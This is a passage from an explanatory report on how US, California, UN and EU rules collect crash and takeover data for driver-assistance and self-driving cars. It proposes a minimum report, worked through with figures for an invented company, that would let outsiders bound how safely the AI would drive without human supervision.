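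The automated driving category includes prototypes with a safety driver at the wheel. A company must therefore report a crash in which its supervised test car scrapes a parked car, but Tesla doesn't have to report the same scrape by a customer's car running FSD. NHTSA expects about 3,700 new crash reports a year for driver assistance and 5,400 for automated driving. The two totals aren't comparable, because nearly half of the 5,400 will be minor crashes that makers of driver assistance don't have to report.

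### Why NHTSA declined to ask for more

In May 2026, NHTSA sought approval to keep collecting these reports for another three years. It rejected the changes proposed in many of the fourteen public comments it had received (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

NHTSA kept the thirty-second window to allow for the time a handoff takes and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on, and because a different window would make new reports hard to compare with old ones. The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), had asked for five seconds, to match UN rules. Companies could satisfy both sides by reporting how many seconds before the crash the system had switched off. Each regulator could then apply its own window, and new reports would still be comparable with old ones.

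NHTSA declined to require mileage because it uses the reports as an early warning of defects. It said the program was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies, and that it could ask for mileage during an investigation. That reasoning is sound when the aim is to find defects. For example, Pony.ai's rounding error needed fixing after one crash, regardless of how far its cars had driven.

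That reason is weaker when the aim is to monitor a growing fleet. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, calls it worrying that Tesla's reported crashes keep reaching new monthly records. Without mileage, nobody can tell whether the cars are crashing more often per mile or people are using the systems more. The Alliance complains that the data are of limited use because they don't account for the number of vehicles or miles. Its members could supply those numbers, but the Alliance instead asks NHTSA to end reporting for driver assistance.

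NHTSA also refused to require reports of near-misses and "successful automated interventions", such as a car braking by itself in time, because of the extra work for companies. When a human takes over and avoids contact, that goes unreported too, because it isn't a crash. NHTSA rejected independent verification of the reports, which it said would delay them, and instead compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints.

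These limits could still change, because NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation and says it will reconsider the thirty-second window when it does. The law firm Honigman expected a proposal before April 2026 (*NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*), but NHTSA was still planning it in late May. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was also working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Those requirements wouldn't by themselves produce data on takeovers.

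### California's old disengagement reports

California used to collect some of the data that the federal order leaves out. Companies testing self-driving cars there filed a yearly report of their automated miles, their disengagements and the reasons for those disengagements. According to the California State Assembly, a disengagement counted if the technology had failed or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately.

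Companies had a lot of influence over the number of miles per disengagement, a figure that looked like a safety score, because they judged for themselves when safety had required a takeover. Even the state's own descriptions of the rule differ. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which ran the program, writes in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

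Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles with identical software, and each company's drivers take over 400 times. One company reports every takeover, or one per 250 miles. The other reports only the 10 it considers necessary for safety, or one per 10,000 miles, so its record looks 40 times better.

A company could also raise its miles per takeover by testing on easier roads. If its drivers take over every 500 miles in town and every 10,000 miles on freeways, splitting the miles evenly gives about 950 miles per takeover. Doing 90 percent of the driving on freeways raises that to about 3,400, with no change in the software.

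### What replaced them

California dropped the disengagement reports in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new requirements, and the DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) gives their detailed wording shortly before adoption. The new requirements, apart from the crash reports, were due to start 120 days after the rules took effect.

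| Report | What a company must include | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a test driver takes over because of a malfunction or degraded performance | Precautionary takeovers |
| Immobilizations | Each time a driverless car is stuck in a traffic lane until someone drives or retrieves it | Cars that eventually move off by themselves |
| Hard braking | Each time the system brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph), where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Braking by the test driver, and braking on slower streets |
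| Mileage | Each test car's automated miles every month, with and without a test driver | Road type, weather and time of day |
| Crashes | The full federal crash report | Near-misses |

Companies therefore no longer have to report a precautionary takeover if nothing malfunctioned. The DMV concluded that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and wanted data on failures rather than on how cautious a company's drivers were.

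The new definition still leaves companies some discretion, because it's unclear whether software that runs normally but misjudges a situation has malfunctioned. In Seegert and colleagues' German tests, a company would probably have had to report the takeovers in which the system lost track of an object, but not the false positives. It could have argued for or against reporting the takeovers in which the van got stuck behind parked vehicles. The rule does close one loophole, since a company must report a failure even if a simulation predicts it would have been harmless.

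California no longer collects the total number of takeovers. The DMV was right that this count made a poor safety score, but it also put an upper limit on how bad the unaided rate could be. Suppose a test driver brakes hard for a pedestrian whom the software has misjudged. If the company decides that nothing malfunctioned, the event won't appear under system failures, and it won't appear under hard braking because the human did the braking.

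### UN and EU rules

UN rules for driver assistance are narrower than the American order in one respect and broader in another. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision that injures someone who then needs medical help, or that sets off an airbag or a similar device. The manufacturer must notify the authority that approved the car if the system was on at the time or, according to a passage the Alliance quotes, in the previous five seconds. "On" includes standby, when the system isn't steering, so if a driver's override puts the system into standby, the five seconds don't begin until it switches off.

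A proposed revision would add regular reports with set measurements, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules. When a UN working party discussed it in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions. The head of the drafting group replied that the revisions were meant to allow new uses, not to correct safety problems. The working party's chair said he would welcome safety data from any country. Regulators were thus extending what these systems may do, with little evidence from their use so far.

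The UN adopted its first global regulation on automated driving on June 24, 2026. It requires manufacturers to monitor their cars in use and report on them, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The details may change. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists topics for future work, including remote assistance, which the first version doesn't address, and improving the rules on deactivation and reporting.

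The EU's AI Act, which covers AI in general, defines causation more broadly. A serious incident is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to serious harm, such as a death, so harm can count even if it reached a patient through a doctor who followed the AI's advice. But the AI's provider is the first to judge whether the AI was a likely cause, and it may prefer to blame the doctor. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle-approval law, so this definition matters more for hospitals than for driving.

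### A minimum report

None of these rules would let an outsider estimate how a supervised AI would perform without human supervision. The table lists what a report would need to make that estimate possible, with example entries for one year from an invented company whose cars all have safety drivers.

| Field | Reason for including it | The invented company's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the AI on and off, by condition | Shows whether drivers save the AI for easy driving | Highways: 6 million on, 1 million off. Town, dry daylight: 3 million on, 1.5 million off. Town, dark or wet: 1 million on, 2.5 million off |
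| Takeovers, by who started them and why | Shows how much of the record depends on humans | System: 1,500. Driver: 4,000 planned, 3,500 precautionary, 1,000 urgent |
| Crashes, by time since disengagement | Lets readers choose their own engagement window | 6 with the AI on at impact, rising to 14 within 5 seconds, 18 within 10 and 20 within 30 |
| Remote help, with advice and driving listed separately | Reveals humans outside the car | 500 requests for advice, 3 cases of remote driving |
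| Independent review of randomly chosen takeovers | Estimates what the AI would have done | 500 reviewed: 5 would have ended in a crash, 485 would not, 10 unclear |
| Team rate | Measures the present risk to the public | 2 crashes per million miles |
| Bounds on the unaided rate | Show the possible risk without the drivers | 4 to 50 crashes per million miles |

The AI drove 10 percent of its miles on dark or wet town streets, while the drivers drove half of theirs there, so a simple comparison with manual driving would mislead. Counting only crashes in which the AI was on at impact would give a rate of 0.6 per million miles, less than a third of the team rate.

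The bounds come from the review. The AI would have crashed in at least 5 of the 500 takeovers (1 percent), and in at most 15 (3 percent) if every unclear case would have ended in a crash. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to 0.3 to 4.9 percent, or 33 to 490 crashes among all 10,000 takeovers. Adding the 6 crashes without a takeover gives 39 to 496 in 10 million miles, or about 4 to 50 per million.

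Without the review, the bounds would have been 0.6 and 1,000 per million miles, so checking one takeover in twenty lowers the upper bound by a factor of about 20. Even the lower bound is now twice the team rate, which is good evidence that the drivers prevent more crashes than they cause.

This depends on the quality of the review. The reviewers should choose the sample themselves, because a company could otherwise pick harmless takeovers. They would need the recordings and probably a simulator, despite its weaknesses. Two reviewers should judge each case separately and publish how often they agreed. They also need an "unclear" category so that they don't record guesses as data.

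The same fields would work for other kinds of AI with different units, such as patients for a hospital or conversations for a chatbot.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Carmakers object most strongly to the work that reporting requires. NHTSA estimates that complying with the current order takes about 19,200 hours a year across 110 companies, or 175 hours each. The Alliance considers this far too low, because a carmaker has to examine every crash it hears about to find the few it must report. Between 2018 and 2022, its members sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury and damage claims a year under a separate rule. As driver assistance spreads to most new cars, carmakers will have to check more of these claims.

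That is a fair criticism of NHTSA's estimate, but a computer can calculate most of the minimum report's contents as totals from driving logs. The main exception is the review of individual takeovers. If two people each spent 20 minutes on every case, reviewing 500 takeovers would take about 330 hours of combined work, which is manageable for a company that runs a test fleet. A carmaker whose cars don't send back driving data couldn't count takeovers at all. Regulators could therefore require the full report only from companies that advertise a safety record or want to remove their supervisors.

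Confidentiality is a harder problem. NHTSA lets companies claim that three fields in federal crash reports are business secrets: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Tesla files about 85 percent of all driver-assistance reports. Lambert found that Tesla hides all three fields in virtually all of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota hide almost none of their descriptions.

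NHTSA sees the full reports, so confidentiality doesn't stop it from finding defects. But it can't share confidential material with anyone else, including state governments. California avoids the problem for the self-driving cars it regulates by requiring the full report directly from the company.

A description might reveal something useful to a competitor, but it's hard to see why Tesla would need to hide nearly all of its descriptions when other large carmakers don't. A compromise would be to publish standard entries for who was steering and when and why the system switched off, since these reveal little about how the software works. Code letters could replace the names of software versions, so researchers could still group crashes by version.

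A company with cautious drivers would look worse on a raw takeover count, because they take over more often, but much less so on the unaided rate. Suppose the invented company's drivers made another 10,000 takeovers, all of them unnecessary. The takeover rate would double, but the share of takeovers that would have ended in a crash would fall by half, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, so the estimate would still be 100 crashes. The reviewers would need a larger sample to keep the bounds as narrow, which would mean some extra work for the company.

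The most serious objection is that publishing takeovers could put people in danger. A company that wanted a lower number could tell its drivers to wait longer before stepping in, and some would wait too long. Regulators should therefore never set a target for takeovers or rank companies by them. Publishing the team rate alongside takeovers also helps, because crashes from skipped takeovers would raise it. If the invented company's drivers skipped a random tenth of their takeovers, the fleet would have about 9 more crashes a year, and its team rate would rise from 2 to 2.9 crashes per million miles.

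If drivers started waiting too long to take over, the extra crashes in a small fleet might not show up for years. Reviewers should therefore also examine some close calls in which nobody took over, and companies should have to disclose their instructions to drivers. The close calls could reveal the delays before anyone was hurt.
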